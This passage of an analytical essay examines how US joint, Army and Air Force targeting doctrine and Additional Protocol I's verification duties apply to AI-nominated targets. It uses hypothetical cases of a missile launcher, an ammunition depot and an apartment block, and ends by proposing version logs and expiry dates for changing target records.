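The list test made sense when a list was a document that staff drew up and a commander signed. The joint lists are now kept in the national database, which, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, continuously copies its contents among hundreds of servers. Targeting staff pass approved lists electronically to the systems that control forces. An entry added in a second can soon appear on screens around the world, where it looks the same as one that a board debated for an hour, so critics could fairly object that a place on the list no longer shows that anyone deliberated.

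Supporters of the list view have a good reply, because the joint target list is by definition a list of *validated* targets. If a program added an apartment block by itself, the database would contain an error, and the block would still be unanticipated. A program also cannot validate a target by applying preset criteria. The U.S. Army has staff sort nominations into "targets" and "suspected targets" by tests such as how precisely they know the location. For an enemy artillery battery, staff might have to know the location to within 150 meters for cannon fire but only to within a kilometer for attack aircraft. Software could run that test instantly, but the result would show only that a weapon could hit the battery, not that the battery meets the legal and command criteria for validation.

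Speed alone is weak evidence of whether a target is planned or unanticipated. The Army says that developing a target may take weeks or months at a joint headquarters but minutes or hours in a tactical unit, so people were already making quick targeting decisions before software sped up the process.

The reply gives up the simplest version of the test, in which an officer only has to check the list. Someone now has to open the record behind the entry and find the person who validated it. The Joint Chiefs mention rules that protect the integrity of the database, but they do not say whether each addition needs a named approver. If an entry has no named approver, the literal reading still defines the labels clearly, but nobody can apply it with confidence.

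### Validation in bulk

A harder objection applies even if a human approved every entry. Suppose software proposes 3,000 sites before a war and a board validates all of them in one six-hour session, spending about seven seconds on each. Every site goes on the joint target list, and none of them can then be unanticipated. If the software moves one to the top of its ranking during the war, forces that strike it are striking a known, validated target. The doctrinal norm that all but unanticipated targets should come from deliberate targeting would formally be met, though almost nobody had studied the sites.

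The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no minimum time for validation, let the joint force commander delegate it, and make outside vetting optional. The requirement for a folder on each target would slow a board less than it once did, because a web service can assemble folders on request from existing databases. According to Odom, the main advantage of deliberate targeting is capacity, while dynamic targeting soon runs short of people because one officer can confirm only so many targets an hour. A headquarters with thousands of machine nominations therefore has a practical reason to get them approved early.

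Bulk validation cannot make the 3,000 sites *planned*, however, because nobody has yet selected them for a cycle or prepared action against them. The Joint Chiefs require an estimate of collateral damage, the risk a strike poses to civilians and protected objects, for every target that planners have matched with a weapon, so a site that moves up to the prioritized list should get at least one more examination. The danger is that a hurried board could move thousands of sites from unanticipated to unscheduled in an afternoon, and officers who later saw "unscheduled" might assume that someone had studied them.

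Defenders of the list reading can answer that the label "planned" would still be accurate, because a board accepted those targets in advance and its members are answerable for that. Spending seven seconds per target is a failure of validation, and calling the sites "unanticipated" would hide who was responsible for it. An investigator could also show the haste from the record by dividing the length of the meeting by the number of targets.

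That answer works as a defense of the definitions, but it is less useful to an officer who has ten minutes to decide on a strike and uses the label as a quick guide to how much checking has already happened. "Unscheduled" is a reliable guide only if the board checked the target carefully. There seems to be no public account of a US board validating machine nominations in bulk, or of how long boards usually spend on each one. Israel rapidly enlarged its target bank for Iran, but the published figures do not show how closely anyone examined the new entries.

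## The view that an expected kind of target counts as planned

If only targets on the approved lists count as planned, the launcher in Case B is unanticipated, even though forces had prepared for launchers of that type. A rival reading gives more weight to those preparations. If the commander has ordered forces to find a class of target, planners have prepared a response, and someone has set software to search for that class, then a detection is expected. The closest doctrinal type is an on-call target, which is a planned target with no set time.

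No author seems to have proposed this view as a rule for targets nominated by software. The case for it comes from passages in joint, Army and Air Force doctrine that deal with other questions, though some of them support it strongly.

### Planning for a target that nobody has located

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint glossary, forces trigger the action planned against an on-call target when the target is "detected or located". A target can therefore count as planned before any sensor has picked it up. This makes it hard to insist that planners needed a file on this particular launcher, though the definition also fits a launcher that analysts studied for months and then lost track of.

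The Joint Chiefs' wording for matching a new detection to an existing plan also supports this view. It refers to a potential target that meets requirements staff set during deliberate targeting. On the on-call reading, those requirements could describe a kind of target, such as a type of launcher in a certain area, or identify one listed object.

The Joint Chiefs define unanticipated targets by reference to the whole "operational environment", which is much larger than the quarry where the launcher turned up, so the launcher's exact location matters less than it might seem. Intelligence staff believed the enemy had about thirty launchers, so they expected launchers somewhere in the area.

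Guidance on time-sensitive targets goes further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staff to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible before such a target appears. A command that faces ballistic missiles, for instance, would keep target folders on them in advance. The joint force commander can validate "a target or set of targets" as time-sensitive, rank it, and accept a higher risk in striking it "whenever and wherever" it turns up. The U.S. Army describes time-sensitive targets as "a very small or limited number of planned targets". If the commander had validated a set of launchers this way, there would be a good case for counting any launcher in that set as planned.

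But the joint glossary also describes some time-sensitive targets as fleeting targets of opportunity, the category that doctrine contrasts with planned targets. "Set of targets" is also ambiguous, since it could mean thirty launchers that analysts have listed individually or an open description covering any launcher that forces later find. Only the open description supports the on-call reading, and the Joint Chiefs do not say which they mean.

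### Choosing the kind of target first

The U.S. Army plans in much the order that the on-call reading needs. Its targeting method has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In the decide step, staff choose what to look for, where to look, who can find it and how to attack it. The commander approves the results in several documents:

- The high-payoff target list sets the priorities, sometimes by category.
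- Attack guidance sets out when and how to strike, and can use "general target descriptions".
- Target selection standards limit how imprecise or old a report can be.
- The collection plan assigns drones, radars and other sensors to the search.

Units then detect targets, strike them (the deliver step) and assess the damage. If software scans drone footage for launchers under such a plan, any launcher it finds is what the commander asked for. The Army also defines validation as the commander's approval of targets for a target list worksheet or the high-payoff list, so where an entry on that list is a category, the commander has arguably validated the category.

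Staff still check an object after it matches the list. The detect step starts with positive identification, which means confirming that the object is a high-payoff target, with a second sensor if necessary. A targeting or artillery intelligence officer then checks its priority and compares the report with the selection standards. The U.S. Army also tells staff to revisit validation when new intelligence arrives, and a report of a launcher beside a quarry counts as new intelligence. Specific targets and their locations go into a separate document, the targeting synchronization matrix.

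Software can also find things that nobody described. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, matches AI methods to the four steps in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. For the detect step, he suggests pattern association and anomaly detection. Pattern association finds objects that resemble known examples, such as launchers. Anomaly detection flags departures from the usual, such as a truck that visits an empty barn every night. A commander can order a search for anomalies, but planners can hardly prepare a suitable strike on something they cannot describe. The on-call reading therefore covers launchers but not most anomalies.

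US Air Force doctrine gives this view mixed support. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that deliberate targeting can create on-call missions, which deal with targets through a concept of operations set in advance. In one example, forces watch a building that becomes a target only when some critical person, group or equipment arrives. Planners there prepare for a condition before anyone has seen it met, much as the on-call reading suggests. But the chapter on dynamic targeting also recommends keeping on-call aircraft ready for unexpected "emerging targets", so the aircraft on alert in Case B are weak evidence that their target was planned.

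The US Air Force has since revised that publication. According to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the new version includes 50 revised definitions from Joint Publication 3-60 and treats dynamic targeting as a process, not a type of mission. This fits the on-call reading, since a planned target can go through a fast process and remain planned. But the revised definitions may have changed the wording that reading relies on.

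### The launcher, the depot and the apartment block

The on-call reading classifies the launcher in **Case B** as an on-call target, while the list-status reading does not. This classification would be better supported if the commander had also validated launchers of this type as a time-sensitive set. The label could affect who approves the strike. Under the older US Air Force text, crews normally hold engagement authority (the power to approve a particular strike) for planned events in the air tasking order, but may need clearance if the order did not specify their target before takeoff. It is debatable whether the word "launchers" specifies a target.

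The depot in **Case A** stays unscheduled because nobody has prepared a strike on it. It would be on-call if the commander had ordered aircraft to stand by for any listed depot that started issuing ammunition, because the trucks at the gate would then trigger a prepared plan.

In Case C, the result depends on how strictly the reading is applied. Almost every commander wants forces to find enemy command posts, so under a loose version the apartment block would count as planned from the first flag on Monday, three days before any officer noticed it. Under a stricter version, based on what forces had prepared, the block remains unanticipated because nobody had planned an attack on a command post in an occupied residential building. The Air Force's watched building is different because people had chosen it and were waiting for a particular event there.

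The search order has to include the class of target before the detection, or staff could make any target count as planned by adding its class afterward. The officer therefore could not make the target count as planned by adding "buildings where two officers' phones connect" to the search order on Thursday.

A missile launcher is military by nature, but an apartment block normally becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a building may lose that status when enemy forces leave. A vision model can recognize a launcher by its shape, but the shape of an apartment block does not show that officers are running a battle from inside. Approval by class is therefore much safer for types of equipment than for buildings that become targets through their use.

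### How wide the class can be

The on-call reading does not limit how broad a class can be. The search orders in this table are invented, and each assumes that planners have prepared a response.

| Search order | Detections that would count as planned | What the commander has decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Find one launcher that analysts tracked last week | That launcher | Which object to strike, but not where or when |
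| Find launchers of one type in the northern desert | Any such launcher there | The type, the area and the weapon |
| Find enemy military vehicles | Tanks, supply trucks, ambulances that the software mislabels | That enemy vehicles are generally worth striking |
| Find anything that supports enemy operations | Nearly everything the software flags, including the block in Case C | Very little |

The broader the order, the fewer targets count as unanticipated, and the more the commander is approving search criteria instead of individual targets. One sentence in an order could determine whether hundreds of later detections count as planned. Lawyers and intelligence staff who wanted a say in those strikes would need to review the criteria before the search began, as well as the objects it found.

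According to U.S. Army doctrine, commanders keep time-sensitive targets few because these targets tie up forces and can disrupt other plans. The Army also warns that too many priorities on the high-payoff list dilute the search. Software may weaken this second limit, because once a model can scan all the imagery for ten types of vehicle, adding an eleventh may take analysts little extra work. Commanders would then have less reason to keep the list short.

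### What has to wait for the place and the hour

Planned targets are "known to exist", a phrase that fits approval by class awkwardly. Staff may know that the enemy has about thirty launchers without knowing that a particular object is one of them. It could be a decoy or a crane from the quarry. The Joint Chiefs describe mobile missiles as "known but not located", which fits a real launcher that has been out of sight, but staff first have to establish that the object is a launcher.

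Other facts are specific to a time and place. Quarry workers may be on shift at ten past two and gone by six. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that estimates of a weapon's effects apply to particular conditions, and that relatively minor variations can make them inaccurate. An estimate for a launcher in open desert would not apply to one parked beside a site office.

Supporters of the on-call reading can reply that forces make these checks at execution anyway. On-call targets go through the fix step, in which sensors confirm the target's identity and location, and later steps include validation and a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs give an example from Afghanistan in 2003, where a task force had prioritized a target in the Sami Ghar mountains, tracked it and broadcast radio warnings to civilians to stay away. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target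 outside a remote village. Most of the preparation was already done, but the force still used imagery that night to assess the risk of collateral damage at that spot, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. But staff had already singled out this particular target, so the example does not show that approving a whole class would have been enough.

The reply is sound, but it leaves "planned" with a narrow meaning. If staff can check identity, surroundings and civilian presence only once the launcher appears, "planned" means only that the commander wanted launchers struck and that a weapon is ready, not that anyone has examined this launcher. Planners can choose a suitable weapon in advance, and lawyers can advise on the class of target, but nobody can count the people in the quarry beforehand. Staff also have little time to examine the launcher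 once it appears. The US Air Force warns that staff in dynamic targeting may give less thought to fuze settings or the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of collateral damage.

The label "planned" might even weaken the identity check. Italy entered a reservation to an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, NATO (2016), maintaining that only dynamic targeting always requires forces to acquire positive identification at the execution stage. An on-call target would normally still need that check, because forces usually strike it dynamically. But staff who noticed only the label might assume that someone had identified the launcher days earlier.

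### Approving a class and approving its members

A commander who approves a class of targets decides that things of that kind are worth striking, with a certain priority, weapon and level of risk. Approving a particular member also requires judging that the object belongs to the class, that it is still there, and that striking it now would comply with the law and the commander's orders. The commander can approve the class weeks ahead, but nobody can fully approve a member until forces have found it.

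A detected object may also not belong to the expected class. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 launchers move among 30,000 other large vehicles. A model finds 27 of the launchers and mistakes one in every thousand other vehicles for a launcher. That adds 30 false detections, so fewer than half of the 57 detections are launchers. If the commander extends the search to a region with 300,000 other vehicles and no extra launchers, the model produces about 300 false detections, and only about one detection in twelve is correct. A second source, such as the radio emissions in Case B, would remove many of the errors. But in both searches the commander approved strikes on launchers, and that approval did not cover other vehicles mistaken for them.

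Approval by class also requires that someone can state what the class is. In the Modern War Institute essay, Crifasi cites a study that rejected some AI methods for targeting because they could not explain their results, and calls this a "legal showstopper". Crifasi wants doctrine to specify when a human must intervene, and checking that each target belongs to the class is an obvious candidate. An investigator can later ask whether the object beside the quarry was a launcher if the order was to strike launchers, but a crane could satisfy an order that is in effect to strike whatever a model scores above 90 percent. The commander would then have approved a score without choosing a kind of target, and the on-call reading would no longer apply.

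## The view that the same duties apply whatever the label

On a third view, the doctrinal label only organizes staff work. It affects which team handles a target and how quickly, but not whether a strike is lawful, so on this view machine nominations need no category of their own. Whether the launcher beside the quarry is classed as unanticipated, based on the approved lists, or as on-call, based on the commander's search order, someone has to establish that it is a launcher and not a crane before forces destroy it.

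The Joint Chiefs of Staff come close to this position. They write that "the same general standards for target intelligence diligence and rigor apply" in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but concede in the same sentence that staff may describe a target in less detail when they handle it dynamically. In both cases, they consider a target fully developed when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it, regardless of how thick its folder is.

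### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the legal duties. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. They must take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The article does not distinguish between planned targets and targets of opportunity.

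The international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the fullest recent account of the verification duty in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari divides the duty into four tasks and traces them through NATO's targeting process, which closely resembles the American one. Sari writes about weapons that choose their own targets, but the four tasks apply to any attack. The last column of this table applies them to the apartment block in Case C.

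| Task | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting | Case C at 6 a.m. on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Discovery and target development | Find and fix steps | Two phones that software associates with enemy officers |
| Judge whether the information is reliable | Quality control before validation | No separate step in Sari's account | Not done |
| Decide whether the object is a lawful target | Validation, then the commander's approval | Target step | Not done |
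| Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that staff verified | Positive identification before the strike | Identification, which tracking then maintains | Easy for a building, but staff have verified nothing yet |

In dynamic targeting, one small team often performs these tasks in quick succession. The reliability check is not a separate step there, so it may well be the first thing a hurried team neglects. It is also the most important check in Case C, because the case depends on whether the phones belong to the people the software matched them to. Sari considers this kind of check hard to automate, since assessing a source's credibility usually takes qualitative judgment.

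Sari's analysis also limits the legal weight of either earlier reading. The duty applies to the particular object that forces will attack, so a commander cannot fulfil it by approving launchers as a class. International judges have taken the same approach. The tribunal that tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

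Putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty either. Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals state this explicitly, and that the British manual requires constant review of target lists. Staff validate a target as its folder describes it, sometimes weeks before the attack. The ammunition depot in Case A has been on its list for four months, so staff must check that it is still a depot and find out what now surrounds it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that outdated records appear to have caused the strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people.

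The duties continue once an attack is under way. If it becomes apparent that a target is not a military objective, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give American forces the same instruction, without distinguishing between deliberate and dynamic targeting.

### The American position

The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Its forces work from the Law of War Manual, which the Department of Defense describes as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, compares the July 2023 revision with the 2016 version. In 2016 the department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates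 that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that a target is military, and speculation is not enough. Voss doubts that the change will matter much in practice, because commanders seem to need the same evidence as before.

Article 52(3) of the Protocol has a more specific rule for homes, requiring an attacker who doubts whether a dwelling is in military use to presume that it is not. The United States accepted the same wording in a treaty on mines and booby traps. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, concludes that Article 52(3) reflects customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol. The officer who opens the entry for Case C should therefore start by presuming that the building is a civilian apartment block.

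Another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series quotes the department's rule that forces may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. States differ on how much doubt is acceptable. According to Sari, Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. As Sari describes them, none of these thresholds depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic.

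The software's confidence score for the apartment block, which never falls below 55 out of 100, would meet the Norwegian threshold only if someone had tested the score as a probability that the enemy is using the building as a command post. A score that measures how well the phone data fit a pattern is not enough to meet the legal test.

The department also gives examples of feasible precautions. Forces can gather more information, for instance by observing the target with a drone, and can review approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information warrants it. The imagery that moved the depot up 206 places in the ranking is new information, so it is a reason to recheck the depot as well as to strike it.

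### How urgency changes what is feasible

The duty is to take *feasible* precautions, and "feasible" is accepted to mean practicable in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. For the Department of Defense, the relevant circumstances include the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage. When time is short, the department allows decisions "at the speed of relevance". Boothby agrees that troops under fire cannot check as much as people planning a future attack.

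Staff may therefore lawfully do less checking on a target that is about to leave than on one that is staying. The launcher in Case B could be gone within the hour. In that time staff can look again with another sensor, compare the radio emissions and check the quarry for workers. They cannot watch the launcher for three days, and the law does not require them to.

This weakens the simplest form of the view, because urgency often puts a target into dynamic targeting and also reduces what the law requires. Still, the label is a poor guide for a lawyer judging how much time is available. An on-call launcher is a planned target, yet staff may have only minutes to deal with it. The depot is unscheduled, and the trucks at its gate may leave today, but its buildings will still be there tomorrow.

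### Urgency that the software creates

Voss wants the department to distinguish the time needed to gather more information from the time available before the military advantage changes or the danger to friendly forces becomes immediate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a related idea, the target's "window of vulnerability", to set how fast staff must act. Staff estimate this window when they fix the target's position and update it as they track the target. It can shorten because the enemy moves, but not because software has changed the target's ranking.

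Software can still leave a headquarters short of time. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". The people who check the results may not speed up as much. Suppose five analysts each spend twelve hours a day checking nominations. They can give each nomination six hours of work if there are ten a day, but only twelve minutes if there are 300, the output a European general described to The Economist. The apartment block would get a thirtieth of the checking time even though nothing about it had changed. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes the same problem in crises between states, where AI shortens the time for a response while the uncertainty remains.

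It is debatable whether this kind of time pressure lowers the legal standard. Neither Sari nor the quoted passages of the manual address this question directly, so both answers below are interpretations of the general rule.

On the permissive answer, it does, because feasibility depends on all the circumstances, including a long queue of nominations. Sari accepts that attackers may take account of competing demands on scarce intelligence and surveillance. A force that stopped to examine every nomination might also lose to an enemy that did not. The officer with twelve minutes would have to check the apartment block as well as that time allowed.

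On the strict answer, a force cannot create a shortage of time and then use it as an excuse. An essay on urban warfare on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) supports this. It argues that the duties to verify targets and avoid civilian harm have no set time limit, and that commanders must gather information well before they plan an attack so that they are not acting blindly when time runs short. Sari cites a similar argument by the lawyer Kimberley Trapp that states must develop the means to gather information in proportion to their resources. A military that can afford software to produce 300 nominations a day can presumably afford more than five people to check them, and it can also set the software to produce fewer.

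The two answers partly concern different people. An officer who received the block with twelve minutes to spare may have acted reasonably even if the command that sent the 300 nominations did not. Boothby's provisional view is that the duty of good faith extends to those who procure, test, install and monitor automated systems. Boothby was discussing defenses against hypersonic and cyber attacks, but the same reasoning could cover whoever set the number of nominations.

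### The apartment block on Thursday morning

Article 57 requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", and nobody intended to attack the apartment block until Thursday. This weakens the argument that the force had 72 hours to check the building and wasted them. Even on the strict answer, a force does not have to investigate everything its software flags.

The time still available matters more. At six on Thursday morning the officer can either strike that day or spend another day checking. Nothing known about the building makes waiting impractical, since its window of vulnerability has no known end. Even if a crowded queue can excuse a short check in general, it cannot excuse one here, because the officer can hold off the strike until someone has time for a longer check.

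Supporters of a quick strike could fairly reply that the officers may leave the building, but that claim needs evidence about the enemy. The phones have connected from the building for three days, which suggests, if anything, that whoever carries them is staying. An intercepted order to move out by noon would make the target urgent, unlike the age of the entry, its place in the queue or the aircraft that the software suggests.

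In a day, staff could find out how the software tied the phones to enemy officers, watch the entrances for guards and couriers, look for antennas, and count the families. According to Sari, Denmark's manual calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent of one another. Seventy-two flags based on the same two phones provide only one type of information.

If a day of watching adds no evidence, the presumption that the block is civilian should stand. If it reveals uniformed couriers and a radio room, staff have good evidence of a command post. They then have to decide whether the expected deaths among the families would be excessive. Sari points out that nobody can make that judgment properly before verifying the target, because the attacker has to weigh civilian harm against the advantage of hitting a specific military objective.

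Joint doctrine leads to the same result without settling the legal argument. The block does not need dynamic targeting, so staff can pass it to the deliberate process. The doctrine makes no exception for targets from fast software.

### Who selected the target

Article 57 places its duties on people who plan or decide upon an attack, so some recent legal debate concerns who or what selects a target. Sari argues that selection is a series of choices, from what kinds of target to look for to whether to strike, and that software can take over some of them.

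"Select" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means choosing among objects that someone has already identified, so nobody selects the apartment block before Thursday, and perhaps not until a commander approves a strike. In the broad sense, it includes finding and identifying the object, so selection begins when the software first flags the block on Monday.

Diplomats in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have changed how they treat the same distinction. Their May 2025 draft described weapons that can "select and engage" a target, with selecting understood to include identifying. The December 2025 draft restored "identify" as a separate function, and the June 2026 version kept it. That version excludes a system if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. Sari favors the broad sense, partly because under a narrow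 one a weapon might fall outside the definition even if a human merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals.

Maven and Israel's Gospel are not autonomous weapons under Sari's classification, because at least one human decision comes between their output and the use of force. The person making that decision may do little more than confirm a suggestion. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, warns that using AI to speed up targeting can encourage people to rely too heavily on unverified output.

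An officer who approves a target with a quick click still has a duty to take precautions. Britain's manual, which Sari cites, holds everyone responsible for precautions who has any discretion over how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. An officer who can approve or reject the apartment block as a target has that discretion, even if software found the building, ranked it and chose the bomb.

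Lawyers disagree more sharply about how much of the verification a machine may do. As Sari presents it, the ICRC holds that machines may perform technical tasks but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Sari rejects this as a general rule. Matching sensor data to a stored description of a target mixes factual and legal judgments, so the line between technical and legal tasks is hard to draw. An autonomous weapon also finds its particular target only after someone has activated it. If a human had to make every legal judgment about that target, no such weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

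Sari would let a machine perform all four verification tasks only if it could verify targets above the legal threshold of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to be involved where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

Both the strict and permissive positions on delegation require human review of the apartment block. The ICRC's position requires a person to judge whether the building is a command post, and Sari's requires human checks because there is time for them and they would probably add confidence. Those checks have to cover the data behind the score. In their contribution to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask who can still meaningfully question automated systems when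 private companies supply the data and the judgments. Staff at the headquarters cannot judge whether the link between the two phones and enemy officers is reliable unless someone there can find out why the software made it.

The positions could differ on the launcher. With an hour, a person can examine the imagery, so both again call for human involvement. With only 90 seconds, the ICRC's position would still require a human to decide that the object was a lawful target. Sari's reasoning could allow the software to decide if its error rate were low enough and a human check would make the force miss its chance to strike.

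## The view that a changing target record needs its own rule

The duty to verify applies to the object that forces are about to attack, but headquarters staff mostly know that object through a record of its name, coordinates, description and score. People validate a target using what its record contains at the time. The doctrinal label shows whether they selected the target before the current cycle, but not whether software has revised the record since. On this view, joint doctrine should keep its four target types and add a rule on which revisions cancel which approvals.

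The argument rests mainly on how target folders work. A web service assembles each folder on request from the current contents of the databases, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that approved damage reports can update those databases automatically. An officer who opens a folder on Wednesday may see different information from what the board saw on Monday under the same identifier. These updates are usually useful because aircraft need current coordinates, but the passages on validation and automation do not require the board to keep a copy of the version it approved.

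### Five kinds of change

The 2018 edition already deals with most changes to a target, though in scattered places and without linking each change to a particular approval.

A target does not need to be validated again when its rank changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the priority of all targets to change continually. A higher rank may be a reason to strike sooner, but it does not change the facts that the board examined. The exception is a score that combines priority with confidence, because a change in the score may reflect new doubt or certainty about what the object is.

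When a target's location changes, staff have to check its new position, because during execution they must determine whether planned targets are "accurately located". If sensors lose a moving target, staff will probably have to fix its position again and may even have to find it again. A move also makes the old aimpoint useless, and it can take the target into another component's area or an area with its own limits on fire. The Joint Chiefs do not say that a move cancels the target's validation.

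A new **identity** weakens the earlier approval more. If the launcher in the record turns out to be a crane, the board validated a launcher that was never there. Besides positive identification, the Joint Chiefs require "combat identification", which means characterizing an object accurately enough to support a decision to engage and continuing to do so throughout the engagement. These checks protect the crane if someone does them properly. The Joint Chiefs don't say what happens to the old list entry when software attaches its record to a different object, but the sensible answer is that the validation lapses.

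Changes in function are harder to see. The Joint Chiefs concede that a target's function is often difficult to discern and has to be inferred from known facts. A building looks the same from above after enemy troops have left it. During execution, staff must ask whether planned targets still contribute to the commander's objectives. They must also cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is no longer lawful, but they can do this only if somebody notices the change.

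Civilians can move into or out of the area around a target while everything else about the target stays the same. Staff provide updated collateral damage estimates when they assign forces, and dynamic targeting requires an estimate before the strike. If civilians move in nearby and raise the expected harm above the limits set for the theater, the decision to approve the strike goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

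Intelligence agencies should also have a chance to raise their concerns again before the commander decides to engage a target, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated." The Joint Chiefs don't specify a number of days. The concerns they mention include losing intelligence, for instance when a strike would destroy a radio station that analysts have been listening to. Agencies first raise such concerns during vetting, which is optional, so a target that skipped vetting may have no earlier concerns to reopen.

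### One target from Monday to Wednesday

Suppose the target is a trailer-mounted radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. It stands in an olive grove, 400 meters from the nearest house. Wednesday's air tasking order begins at 6 a.m., so the prioritized list for that day closes 36 hours earlier, at 6 p.m. on Monday.

| When | What happens | Record | What people have approved or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
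| Monday, 9 a.m. | A board validates the radar | Version 1: in the grove, 400 meters from a house | That this radar is a lawful target and fits the commander's guidance |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | Staff choose a bomb and an aimpoint and estimate collateral damage | Version 1 | A strike on that spot in the grove |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The commander approves Wednesday's prioritized list | Version 1 | The radar's priority for Wednesday |
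| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | Software raises the score from 60 to 85 after new radar emissions | Version 2: same place, higher score | Nothing new |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | The radar moves 300 meters, and software updates the coordinates | Version 3: 100 meters from a house | Nothing new |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Aircraft arrive | Version 3 | Whatever staff and crew have rechecked by then |

Monday's validation still covers the radar on Wednesday if sensors tracked it throughout the move and it still serves the enemy's missiles, because the board judged what the radar was and what it did. The commander's decision on priority also carries over. Staff need a new aimpoint and a new collateral damage estimate before the strike, because the radar has left the patch of grove the old ones were made for. If the new estimate is too high for the current approver, they also need approval from someone more senior.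 The overnight score does not affect which decisions carry over or what staff must redo.

If there was no sensor coverage on Tuesday afternoon, the radar near the house might be a second one that nobody has validated. Staff would have to establish that it is the radar validated on Monday before they could rely on that validation.

Updating only part of the record could be worse than not updating it. A crew flying with Monday's coordinates would bomb an empty grove. But if the software passed on the new coordinates while the screen still showed the old estimate, the strike would look low-risk even though the bomb would land 100 meters from a house. The radar would be labeled a scheduled target in every row after planners had assigned the aircraft and time, so the label would give no warning.

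### Standards, logs and expiry dates

Some military proposals address parts of this problem. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's software, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article argues that published Australian doctrine has not yet set a standard for judging that decision.

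Its main proposal is a published table with a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and software role. The table would cover five phases, from surveillance to the assessment of effects, and three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive). The software could support a decision, recommend an action, or recommend and execute it. The Cove leaves the standards for the 45 combinations to the defense department. Deliberate and dynamic targeting would remain categories, but the duties within each could vary with what the software had done.

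The article also offers procedures that a unit could try in its next exercise:

- The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud.
- Staff flag a recommendation if the training data are suspect or the model has recently changed. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and can trigger a review afterwards.
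- A second person must approve riskier strikes, within a set maximum delay.
- The legal officer asks five fixed questions, including whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI.

These steps would make it much easier to find out later which model had proposed the radar. They would help less with the radar's move, because they mostly record where a recommendation came from, not what has happened to the target since. The legal officer's questions come closest to addressing the move, since one is whether the proportionality assessment holds against the collateral damage estimate. But an officer looking at Monday's estimate could answer yes in good faith and be wrong.

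The Cove article also calls for a fresh legal review when a targeting model changes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons and methods of warfare, and lawyers are debating whether targeting software needs another review after it is updated, retrained or replaced. The article cites the American government's break with Anthropic as a case in which a supplier changed while doctrine was still catching up. Such a review would examine the software without reopening the thousands of target records that the old model had helped to write.

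A version log would deal with the radar more directly. Each approval would include the number of the record version it relied on, and the system would show what had changed since. The rule could then depend on which of the five kinds of change had occurred. A new identity or function would suspend the validation, and a new location would cancel the aimpoint and the estimate. New civilians nearby would cancel only the estimate, while a new rank would cancel nothing. This scheme extends the doctrine's existing checks but does not appear in the doctrine itself.

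However, a log only helps when the record changes. The outdated record that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab might never have set off a change alert. An expiry date addresses that kind of error by requiring someone to review the record even if it hasn't changed. If validations lasted, say, 90 days, the depot in Case A would also need a new review, because its validation is four months old. An expiry date wouldn't help with the new launcher in Case B or the apartment block in Case C, because neither has an earlier approval that could expire.

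Letting targets expire can also disrupt planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one apparently isolated target can make a whole list ineffective and force planners to find a different set. An expired target should therefore stay on the list, with a block on striking it until someone has checked it, so that planners can anticipate the gap its removal would leave.

### Delay, alerts and existing doctrine

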